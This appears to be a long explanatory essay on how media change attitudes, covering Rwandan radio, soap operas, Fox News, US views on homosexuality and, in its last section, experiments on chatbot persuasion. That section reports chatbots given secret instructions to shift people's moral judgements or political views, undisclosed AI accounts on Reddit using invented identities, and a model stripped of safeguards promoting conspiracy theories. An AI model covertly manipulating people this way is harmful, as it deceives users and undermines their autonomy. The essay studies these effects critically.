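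Even a precise estimate would not show that RTLM made people hate Tutsis. The station also told listeners that they could loot without punishment and that Hutus who refused to join in were accomplices of the enemy. As with Nazi radio, some people who already hated the minority may only have learned that it was safe to attack, and others may have been afraid to refuse.

### A radio drama about reconciliation

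Ten years after the genocide, the organisation LaBenevolencija used radio for the opposite purpose. Its soap opera *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") was about two villages that come into conflict and a young couple from opposite sides who start a peace movement. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, the psychologist Paluck tested the programme on 480 people in 12 communities. She paired similar communities and randomly chose one of each pair to hear *Musekeweya*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Each month for a year, the groups met to listen to four 20-minute episodes, about 16 hours in total.

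Listeners became more willing to let their children marry outside their own group. Someone with a 50% chance of advising against such a marriage would have had about a 40% chance after a year of the programme. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, and that trusting others is not naive. But they were no more likely to accept the programme's lessons about how violence begins, and slightly less likely to accept its lessons about how people recover from trauma.

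Paluck also observed their behaviour. At a farewell party, each community received a stereo and had to decide how to share it. In the health groups, someone usually proposed giving it to the local authority and everyone agreed. At least one person objected in five of the six *Musekeweya* communities, compared with one of the six health groups.

Paluck concludes that the drama changed people's perceptions of social norms and their behaviour more than their personal beliefs, but the study's measures don't separate norms from beliefs cleanly. Most of the "beliefs" were factual claims about violence and trauma, several of which most people in both groups already accepted, and no question was directly about liking or disliking the other ethnic group. The "norms" included what people would tell their own children, which is partly a personal view. Paluck measured the effects at the end of the year,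 so nobody knows how long they lasted.

Discussion among listeners may have helped, but it does not always have good effects. In a later experiment in eastern Congo, Paluck added a talk show that encouraged people to discuss a similar drama. Its listeners talked more, but became less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked.

### Soap operas and cable television

Brazil's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates, fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, though the government had no policy of limiting births. Over the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%, and tens of millions of people watched the evening soap operas of one network, Rede Globo. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 of these soap operas. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under,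 72% had no children and 21% had only one.

Globo's signal reached different areas at different times, partly because governments gave broadcasting licences to political allies. La Ferrara and colleagues compared births before and after it arrived. In any given year, a woman in an area with the signal was 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth, according to the Inter-American Development Bank, where two of the three economists worked. They associate two more years of education with a drop of about the same size. Fertility had not begun to fall faster in these areas before Globo arrived, and the effect appeared almost immediately afterwards.

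The effect was largest among poorer women and those over 25, who seem to have stopped having children earlier. The chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 1 percentage point for women aged 25 to 34 and by 0.6 or 0.7 points for those aged 35 to 44. Between the ages of 25 and 44, a woman would have had about 0.17 fewer children, which is only about 6% of the national fall of 2.9. Another estimate from the same paper, based on how long an area had received Globo, implies about a sixth of the national fall after ten years. By either estimate, most of the decline had other causes.

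Several findings suggest that the soap operas themselves had an effect, and not just television in general. Parents in areas with Globo more often named children after characters in that year's serials. Births fell most among women close in age to the heroines. A rival network that showed Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect. According to The Communication Initiative, TV Globo argued that its serials reflected social trends instead of causing them. The timing of the fall in births suggests that this is not the full explanation. However, the comparison has the same statistical weakness as the one between Chinese textbooks, because effects may have varied over time and between places. The census also did not ask women how many children they wanted.

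Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied cable television and women's attitudes in rural India, in a paper published in 2009. They interviewed women in 180 villages between 2001 and 2003, a period in which 21 of the villages got cable. The most popular serials showed city women who had jobs, more education and smaller families. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife or that they wanted their next child to be a boy. They also reported more say in household decisions, and fewer became pregnant.

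Within two years, cable television removed between 45% and 70% of the difference between rural and urban women's attitudes. Panel surveys in rich countries, by contrast, typically find that attitudes change by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade.

There are reasons to doubt that values changed so fast. Women may have learned from television which answers educated city people would approve of, though this would not explain the fall in pregnancies. Only 21 villages got cable during the study, and they may have been modernising in other ways, although Jensen and Oster found no similar shift in attitudes before cable arrived. Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones later reanalysed the data and argued that some of the results depended on how Jensen and Oster combined the answers into indexes. Jensen and Oster defended their findings. The surveys ended too soon to show whether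 the new attitudes lasted.

A later American case shows how such comparisons can go wrong. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine estimated that the reality show *16 and Pregnant*, first broadcast in 2009, had reduced teenage births by about 4%. David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner then showed that birth rates in places with more and fewer viewers were already trending differently before the show began.

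### Partisan news and campaign messages

Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used these differences in timing in a 2007 study of more than 9,000 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox by the 2000 election. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in similar towns without the channel. They estimated that Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican to do so, depending on how they counted the audience. They also estimated that Fox gained the Republicans about 10,000 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537.

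In 2017, Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu published a study of a longer period, using Fox News's channel number on local cable systems. People watch more of a channel with a low number, and the number seemed to have little to do with local politics. Among people who watched two and a half more minutes of Fox a week because of its number, the Republican vote was 0.3 percentage points higher. Using a model of how viewers choose news and how the news changes them, Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that without Fox, the Republican vote would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008.

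The 2008 figure is much less reliable than the first estimate. It extrapolates from a few minutes of viewing to the disappearance of an entire channel, and assumes that neither the parties nor other broadcasters would have compensated. But the increase between 2000 and 2008 is plausible, because Fox had gained many viewers and become more conservative.

In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a randomised experiment with 763 regular Fox viewers. They offered some of the viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week for a month, and used quizzes to check that those viewers were watching. CNN was covering the pandemic heavily, while Fox concentrated on violent protests and the supposed dangers of electing the Democratic candidate, Joe Biden.

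By the end of the month, the viewers paid to watch CNN were 7 percentage points more likely than the others to support voting by mail, and 13 points less likely to agree that many more police officers would be shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Biden won. These are substantial changes for committed partisans within weeks of an election. But most went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and two months later the differences had largely disappeared.

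Ordinary campaign messages do even less. On average, they had no effect on votes in the general-election experiments that Kalla and Broockman reviewed in 2018. Most of those experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, so there was less evidence on television and online advertising. Contact worked better in primaries and referendums, where voters could not simply follow their party. Television advertisements can have larger effects, but these may fade quickly. When Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing of advertisements for the governor of Texas in 2006, his support rose sharply, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

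### Regular programmes and single messages

A television channel can get much more of a person's time than a campaign does. A canvasser may talk to a voter for five minutes, while the viewers in the CNN experiment could watch 28 hours in a month and many Brazilians watched a serial almost every evening for years. A campaign also reaches people who have already heard a lot about the candidates, and the other side is usually contacting them too. Fox could influence its audience for years between elections, when fewer people were arguing against it.

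News channels also choose what to cover. A viewer can reject an argument against Biden but can't easily notice that Fox has left out a story. In the CNN experiment, paid viewers became more likely to agree that Fox would not report something bad that Donald Trump had done, but most still returned to Fox.

Entertainment also has the advantage that people watch it for pleasure and may not be on guard against persuasion. Characters can show how a family with one child lives without telling anyone to have fewer children. The results from Brazil suggest that it helps if viewers see the characters as people like themselves. Simply hearing the other side is not enough to win people over. DellaVigna and colleagues found, for example, that Croats in villages that could receive Serbian radio voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists in the late 2000s.

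The difference between the effects of media and campaigns is probably smaller than the best-known studies suggest. Kalla and Broockman tried to include every suitable experiment, whatever its result, whereas some of the media studies became famous because they found an effect. Most single campaign experiments also could not detect an effect as small as half a percentage point, which is roughly what Fox had in 2000.

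These studies measure values only indirectly, through votes, births and prosecutions. People can change their behaviour for many reasons. A woman may have fewer children because she now values independence more, or because she learned from a serial that small families can be respectable and happy. To tell whether a broadcast changed a value, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and see whether their views also changed on subjects the broadcast didn't cover.

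Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei studied the spread of Silvio Berlusconi's commercial television channels across Italy in the early 1980s. The channels showed mostly light entertainment and almost no news. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party's vote share was about one percentage point higher in towns that had received the channels early, and the advantage lasted for five elections. Nearly all Italians could watch the channels by 1994, so the difference came from a few extra years of exposure a decade earlier. People who had watched as children also grew up less interested in civic life and did worse on tests of reading and arithmetic, which suggests that the programmes changed more than their opinion of Berlusconi.

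## Attitudes to homosexuality since the 1980s: fast change without a central controller

In 1988, 72% of Americans disapproved of same-sex marriage and 13% approved, according to figures sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach gave to the Kansas City radio station KCUR (2013). By 2022, 71% thought it should be legal. No single actor controlled what Americans could read or hear during those years, and many powerful actors opposed the change. In 1996 Congress denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, and by 2012 voters in about 30 states had approved state constitutional bans.

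### The rise, the recent fall and the contrast with Russia

The table shows Gallup's poll results. The national figures come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), and the 2004 figures for each party come from Lotz's *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026).

| View | Earlier | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage should be legally valid | 27% (1996) | 71% | 65% |
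| The same, among Democrats | 54% (2004) | 87% | 87% |
| The same, among independents | 48% (2004) | 73% | 67% |
| The same, among Republicans | 22% (2004) | 55% | 37% |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 40% (2001) | 71% | 62% |

The General Social Survey has asked since 1973 whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" was 11.8% in 1973, 13.6% in 1990, and 58.3% in 2018, according to *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021). In the unweighted counts from the survey's *homosex* table, the share was about 62% in 2021 and 61% in 2022.

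Most of the recent fall was among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage dropped by 18 points in four years, much faster than national support had ever risen over a similar period. Some of this drop may reflect people joining or leaving the party, but national support fell too, so some people must have changed their answers. Fortune (2026) reports a growing push in some states to ban same-sex marriage again.

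Disapproval of homosexuality grew in Russia. The share of Russians who called sex between adults of the same gender always or almost always "reprehensible" rose from 68% in 1998 to 76% in 2008 and 83% in a poll reported by The Moscow Times (2018). Levada Center's *Attitudes towards homosexuality, the rights of LGBT people and “propaganda of homosexuality”* (2024) found that support for equal rights for gay men and lesbians had fallen from 47% in 2019 to 30%.

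The Russian government banned "propaganda" of homosexuality to minors in 2013 and extended the ban to all ages in 2022. In 2023 the supreme court declared the "LGBT movement" extremist. Levada interviews people face to face in their homes, so some respondents probably hide tolerant views. But Russian opinion had begun to harden before the 2013 ban, so these laws cannot have started the trend.

### Why generations alone cannot explain it

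Cohort replacement was far too slow to produce the American change. In 2003, 51% of people born after 1980 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 17% of those born between 1928 and 1945, according to The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*. Overall support rose by 44 points in 26 years, but at the usual rate of replacement, a 34-point gap between generations would add only about 16 points in that time. Support also grew within each generation, reaching 70% in the younger group and 31% in the older one by 2013.

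Kranjac and Wagmiller split the change in the General Social Survey more formally. They predicted each person's answer from their year of birth and the year of the survey. They then estimated the change within cohorts by multiplying the effect of the survey year by the number of years, and the part due to replacement by multiplying the effect of birth year by the rise in the average birth year. Between 1973 and 2018 acceptance grew by 46.5 points, of which 27.2 came from change within cohorts and 17.4 from replacement, with 1.9 left unexplained.

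Between 1973 and 1991, cohort replacement added 4.8 points to acceptance, but acceptance within cohorts fell by 4.6, so national opinion hardly moved. Between 2002 and 2018, replacement added 8.2 points and change within cohorts added 21.0. Baunach had earlier found that most of the change in views on same-sex marriage took place within cohorts, and *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020) reached a similar conclusion.

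This makes homosexuality an exception to what panel surveys usually find. Kiley and Vaisey compared two models of how a person answers the same question in successive interviews:

active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled dispositions: answer now = fixed personal tendency + temporary influences

Changed answers tend to last under the first model but not under the second. Of the 183 items, 75 showed no evidence of updating, but all six questions on gay rights showed some. Americans also became much more supportive of legal marijuana in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that change mainly to younger generations replacing older ones.

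Even on gay rights, no more than 5% of people made a lasting change over two years. This fits the national trend of 21 points in 16 years, which is only about 2.6 points every two years. A population's views can therefore change within a generation even though nearly everyone seems settled at any given time, but only if most of those who change move in the same direction and stay there.

### Was the change sincere?

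As approval became normal, some opponents may have started hiding their views. Researchers can check for this with the Implicit Association Test, a computer task in which people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. In one round, people press the same key for gay couples and pleasant words. In another, they press the same key for straight couples and pleasant words. Someone who is slower in the round that pairs gay couples with pleasant words gets a score for anti-gay bias. Because the score depends on reaction times, it is harder to fake than an answer to a pollster.

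Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, analysed about 1.4 million American tests on sexuality. The average anti-gay bias score fell by about 65% between 2007 and 2020, then rose by 9% between 2021 and 2024, from a very low level. Among conservatives it rose by 17%, while liberals stayed close to neutral. Test-takers under 20, who had previously changed fastest, moved back faster than people over 40. A forecast based on the data up to 2020 had predicted that anti-gay bias would keep falling.

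The participants were volunteers on a website, and most were young and had been to college. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted the sample to keep its make-up constant, but this cannot make it representative of the country. Psychologists also dispute what the test measures. People may respond faster only because they have seen many favourable images of gay couples, not because they approve of gay couples.

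Secret ballots are better evidence than surveys because voters have no interviewer to impress. In 2008, 52% of California's voters approved a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage. In 2024, nearly 63% voted to remove it. The political scientists Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk ran a list experiment in 2013 and found no sign that Americans as a whole were exaggerating their support for same-sex marriage. But the economist Katherine Coffman and colleagues found that more people objected to having a gay manager when the method concealed their individual answers. These results suggest that most of the change in views on marriage was sincere, though some people learned to hide other prejudices.

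### Coming out and personal contact

Most people can conceal their sexuality, so many Americans in 1980 had gay relatives and colleagues without knowing it. Few other minorities are spread as evenly across families, regions and parties as gay people are. When gay people came out, relatives who opposed homosexuality had to reconcile that view with their love for them. As tolerance grew, it became safer for others to come out, so still more people knew someone who was openly gay.

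In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld uses Newsweek polls to show that the number of Americans who knew a gay friend or relative rose rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s, and argues that this contact changed attitudes. In a 2013 Pew poll that The Society Pages describes, about a third of the people who had changed their minds on same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone gay. About a quarter said they had grown more open, thought about it more or got older.

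People sometimes misjudge why they changed their minds, and gay people are more likely to come out to those they expect to be kind. To reduce these problems, the sociologist Daniel DellaPosta followed the same people over several years. Those who knew someone gay at the first interview later moved further towards acceptance than those who did not. This makes it less likely that tolerance simply led to contact, although people with gay acquaintances may have been more open to change for other reasons.

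Personal contact with gay people does not always make national opinion more accepting. In Russia, the share of people who said they knew someone gay rose from 3% in 2015 to about 10% in 2024. Of those who did, 64% supported equal rights, more than twice the national figure. But the share of all Russians who felt disgust or fear towards gay people rose from 27% in 2013 to 44% in 2024. Most Russians still knew nobody they recognised as gay, and much of what they heard on the subject came from a hostile state.

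### Television, courts and politicians

Acceptance was already rising before the comedian Ellen DeGeneres came out in 1997 and the sitcom *Will & Grace* began in 1998, although many accounts credit television, and these two events especially, with the change. By the General Social Survey's unweighted counts, the share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 16% in 1991 to 28% in 1996. The programmes may still have helped the trend along. In 2006 the communication scholar Edward Schiappa and colleagues found that students who watched *Will & Grace* more often were less prejudiced, especially if they knew few gay people. However, tolerant students were also more likely to choose the programme.

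Court rulings seem to have changed people's perception of the norm before they changed private views. In 2015, shortly before the US Supreme Court decided whether every state had to allow same-sex marriage, the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck told some participants in an experiment that a favourable ruling was likely and others that it was unlikely. Those told it was likely thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes were no different. Tankard and Paluck also surveyed about 1,000 people several times before and after the ruling in June, and again found that perceived support rose but personal attitudes did not.

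National polls also show little change in support around the ruling. Gallup (2024) put it at 60% in May 2015, 58% just after the ruling and 61% a year later. A ruling may have slower effects, because it leads to weddings that neighbours and relatives attend. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues reported in 2019 that anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast after a state legalised same-sex marriage as before. But in states that had not legalised it themselves, bias rose after the Supreme Court's ruling. States often legalised it because opinion was already changing, so the law may not have caused the faster decline.

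Politicians mostly followed the public. Barack Obama announced support for same-sex marriage in May 2012, when about half of Americans already favoured it. Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign may have mattered more. He openly sought gay voters' support and promised to let gay people serve in the military. Rosenfeld considers the campaign surprisingly important. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose by about six points between 1991 and 1993, but the AIDS epidemic and the activism it provoked were also making gay people more visible, so the campaign's effect is uncertain.

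Political leaders may have more influence over the current reversal. Gallup notes that Republican support fell while conservative leaders were attacking diversity programmes. Democrats, who heard the same arguments from politicians they distrusted, did not change their views. This looks like what Kelman called identification. But nobody has shown that the leaders' statements caused the fall, and the leaders may also have been responding to their voters.

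### A familiar value applied to a new group

Campaigners could appeal to values Americans already held. Opponents had presented homosexuality as a question of religion and sexual morality. From the 1990s, supporters increasingly presented it as a question of equal rights, and later campaigns for marriage stressed love and commitment. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite experiments in which people became more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading arguments that it was not an inherently religious issue. Seeing it this way, a believer could support the legal right and still object on religious grounds.

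Views on adultery support this explanation. In 2025, 90% of Americans still called extramarital affairs morally wrong, compared with 39% for homosexuality, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In Germany the figures were 55% and 5%. If Americans had simply become more permissive, they should have become relaxed about adultery too. Once they saw marriage between two men or two women as the same kind of commitment as other marriages, it was compatible with their belief in fidelity. As with British opposition to the slave trade, people were largely applying a value they already held to a new case.

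### Ten minutes on the doorstep

In Miami in 2015, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the effect of a single conversation on 501 voters. Volunteers and staff from gay and transgender rights organisations visited some of the voters to discuss a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The other voters had a conversation about recycling instead.

In conversations lasting about ten minutes, the canvassers asked voters for their views and listened without judging them. They then asked each voter to describe a time when others had treated them badly for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016 that voters' feelings towards transgender people had improved by more than Americans' feelings towards gay people had between 1998 and 2012, and that the effect was still there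 three months later. Support for the law also increased, and the increase held after voters saw an advertisement attacking the law.

The result attracted close attention because a celebrated 2014 study of similar conversations about same-sex marriage had turned out to rest on fabricated data. Broockman and Kalla had helped to expose the fabrication. In 2020 they published three further experiments with 6,869 voters in seven places, on attitudes to transgender people and unauthorised immigrants. Conversations in which both sides told personal stories again changed attitudes, for at least four months in one experiment, while arguments alone had no effect.

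The effects in the new experiments were much smaller. In the first one, the conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Shifting a population by 0.8 standard deviations would take ten such conversations per person, each as effective as the first, with almost everyone. In Miami, the organisers invited more than 68,000 voters to take a survey and ended up with 501 who answered the door. Meanwhile, national opinion on transgender people has moved in the opposite direction, with the share of Americans who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable falling from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026. There are too few trained canvassers to hold such conversations with a whole population, but there are enough chatbots to do so.

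## Chatbots as persuaders, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments on whether talking with an AI model changes people's minds. Unlike a broadcaster, a model can answer each person's objections. In short text conversations with paid volunteers, the best models now persuade people more than expert humans do. Most of the effect fades within months. A trial in everyday use also found a far smaller effect than those experiments suggest.

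### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments have the same design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk with a model instructed to argue for one side. The others, the control group, chat about something unrelated or don't chat at all. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If both groups start with the same average rating, and the first ends at 62 and the second at 52, the conversation had an effect of 10 points. This is a difference on the agreement scale and doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides, so it is not directly comparable to a persuasion rate or a swing in votes.

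*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a review of seven early studies, from 2023 to 2025, which found models and people about equally persuasive on average, though results varied widely. In a well-known 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had Americans talk with OpenAI's GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

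Two much larger projects appeared together in December 2025, and AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes both. The *Nature* project tested chatbots that promoted a candidate to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points, perhaps because voters there had less settled opinions of their candidates than Americans had of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

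The other project, in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Its preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reports that talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained. Extra training in persuasion made some models up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to each person added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

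### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders who had strong incentives. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

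The table gives the shift in agreement with British policy proposals, compared with a neutral chat.

| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching did not clearly improve the debaters' results, even though it let them practise against the model that had beaten them and see what the model would have written in their place. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of debaters.

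Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' lead to how much information they provided. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

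The test with slower, shorter replies is good evidence that length or speed matters, but it does not show which. Long, instant replies may work because they contain more facts, or because they leave people less time to think of objections. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that correct conspiracy beliefs, tested a model told to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. The conversations were half as long and contained a third fewer claims, but were no less effective. Extra claims may therefore stop helping beyond a certain point, or matter less when a few good facts can refute the belief.

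The contest also took place in writing between strangers, so canvassers could not use their voice or presence. Nobody could paste in prepared text. People in the Roman Empire and in Erie County were influenced most by friends and relatives they already trusted, an advantage no debater or canvasser in these experiments had.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from the opinion experiments again, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People who changed their answers only to please the researchers are unlikely to have kept them changed for ten months, so some of the change was probably sincere. But about 85% of the models' effect had disappeared without anyone setting out to reverse it.

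### Donations and petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether models could get people to give money, since people can change an answer without giving anything up. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, or with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

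*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Only people who entered their name and email address on a separate website counted as having signed. A conversation of about seven minutes with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

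Opinions of the petitions changed much less. In the second study, support rose by about 0.15 standard deviations. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature. The most effective way to get a signature was to let the model combine all the other methods, including emotional appeals and asking people to plan when they would act.

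Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause. The additional signatures came mostly from people who already supported it, so the models were largely getting sympathisers to act. As with radio in Rwanda, a large effect on behaviour does not prove an equally large effect on belief. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first study and the eight in the second, those that changed more opinions did not win more signatures. But with so few versions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link.

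### Moral judgements and value priorities

Few experiments have tested whether chatbots can change people's values rather than their policy opinions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Participants discussed four of the wrongs for five minutes each with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They then rated each wrong again, and 47 of them did so a third time about two weeks later.

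The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but this group had only 26 people. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests they did not notice its purpose.

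This design is vulnerable to regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high answer once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Suppose someone's rating of the same act varies from day to day between 5 and 7, and they happen to answer 7. The chatbot would argue for leniency, and a later answer of 6 would look like persuasion. Low first ratings would tend to rise for the same reason. The average for the neutral conversations would not reveal the problem, because the rises and falls would cancel out.

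Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the wrongs in the neutral condition that were first rated high from those first rated low. Neither group's ratings changed clearly during the five minutes, so the immediate effect of the persuasive chatbot is probably real. By two weeks, however, the ratings that started high in the neutral condition had also fallen.

They argue that the persuasion lasted, because ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed low. But if similar ratings fall within two weeks anyway, the chatbot cannot have caused the whole difference at the end. A fairer test would take wrongs that people first rated equally high and compare the total change since that first rating between the two conditions. The claim that the effect grew over time has little support, since ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation.

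Even a lasting effect might change only attitudes to particular acts, not the values behind them. Participants' views on how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved also changed little and inconsistently.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more directly, with a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults wrote advice for someone facing a real dilemma and then answered questions about what mattered to them. In the second round, most of them first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything. The control group read a fixed text that the same models had helped produce.

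People who had talked with a model gave more weight than the control group to personal goals, such as success, and less to their ties with others. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. It had almost disappeared by the third round, which involved no AI.

The conversation probably brought personal goals to mind for a while rather than giving people new values. The shift happened within minutes, whereas in panel surveys people's views usually change far less in ten years. Psychologists have produced similar short-lived shifts just by getting people to think about particular values.

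The two studies do not contradict each other. Teng and colleagues tried to change a judgement about a case, then asked about the same case again. Rahman and colleagues did not tell the models to change anyone's mind, and they asked about general priorities after a new dilemma. The Rahman result therefore does not show that a chatbot trying to change someone's values would fail.

It does suggest that a model can influence people without being told to persuade them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found the same in spoken conversations, where even a chatbot with no side to argue shifted people's opinions compared with a control group.

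### Eight weeks of everyday use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss an assigned subject, whereas in daily life people choose what to ask a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under everyday conditions, with 3,160 people randomly divided into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to persuade them.

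Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The difference is most likely due to exposure. People use chatbots mainly for practical questions, study and work, so an economic policy may rarely have come up, and uninterested users could change the subject. The open conversation kept users on the policy. It also came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade.

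Hidden argument may also be inherently weaker, because a chatbot cannot make dozens of claims for one side without being noticed. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the groups differed in how much argument they received, how open it was and when they received it.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli reaches a similar view from the lack of evidence that AI persuasion works outside experiments. This lack of evidence is weaker support, because a successful secret campaign would be hard to detect.

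One secret test did become public. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses comments that University of Zurich researchers posted through 34 AI-run accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. They used invented identities and guessed other users' age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

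After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment, Reddit banned the accounts and the researchers withdrew their paper. A draft had reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The researchers hid that the comments came from AI, but readers had asked for an argument and could see they were getting one, so this result doesn't conflict with Kalla's.

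Kalla's experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot's owner could quickly win users over on any question by slipping in arguments. But it tested only one economic policy. Questions about family, religion or how to treat other people may come up more often, and in conversations where the user wants advice. Another eight weeks might have added another point or nothing, whereas many Brazilians watched Globo's serials for years.

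The participants could still read the news and talk with friends who used other chatbots or none. An experiment on scattered individuals cannot show what would happen if everyone around them heard the same arguments, because people would then influence one another and might come to see the chatbot's view as the norm. The experiment also did not test a chatbot that helps people write or a model trained on deliberately slanted data.

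### False claims and corrections

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable persuasive advantage for true claims over false ones. Such an advantage might be expected if models persuade mainly by supplying facts, because more good evidence exists for true claims. The study asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. An automated check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

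In the first of four experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial. This may be partly because its arguments supported a theory they already half believed.

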